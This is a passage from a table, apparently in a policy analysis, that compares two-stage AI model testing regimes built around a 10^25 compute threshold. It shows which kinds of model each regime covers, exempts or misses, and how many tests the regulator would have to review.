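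| Two-stage: thorough test above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt after testing | Misses one | Review thorough tests of about 40 new models |
| Two-stage, with a power to order tests below 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered if the regulator notices it | Exempt after testing | Misses one if nobody notices it | Review about 40 thorough tests, watch smaller models and test a few |
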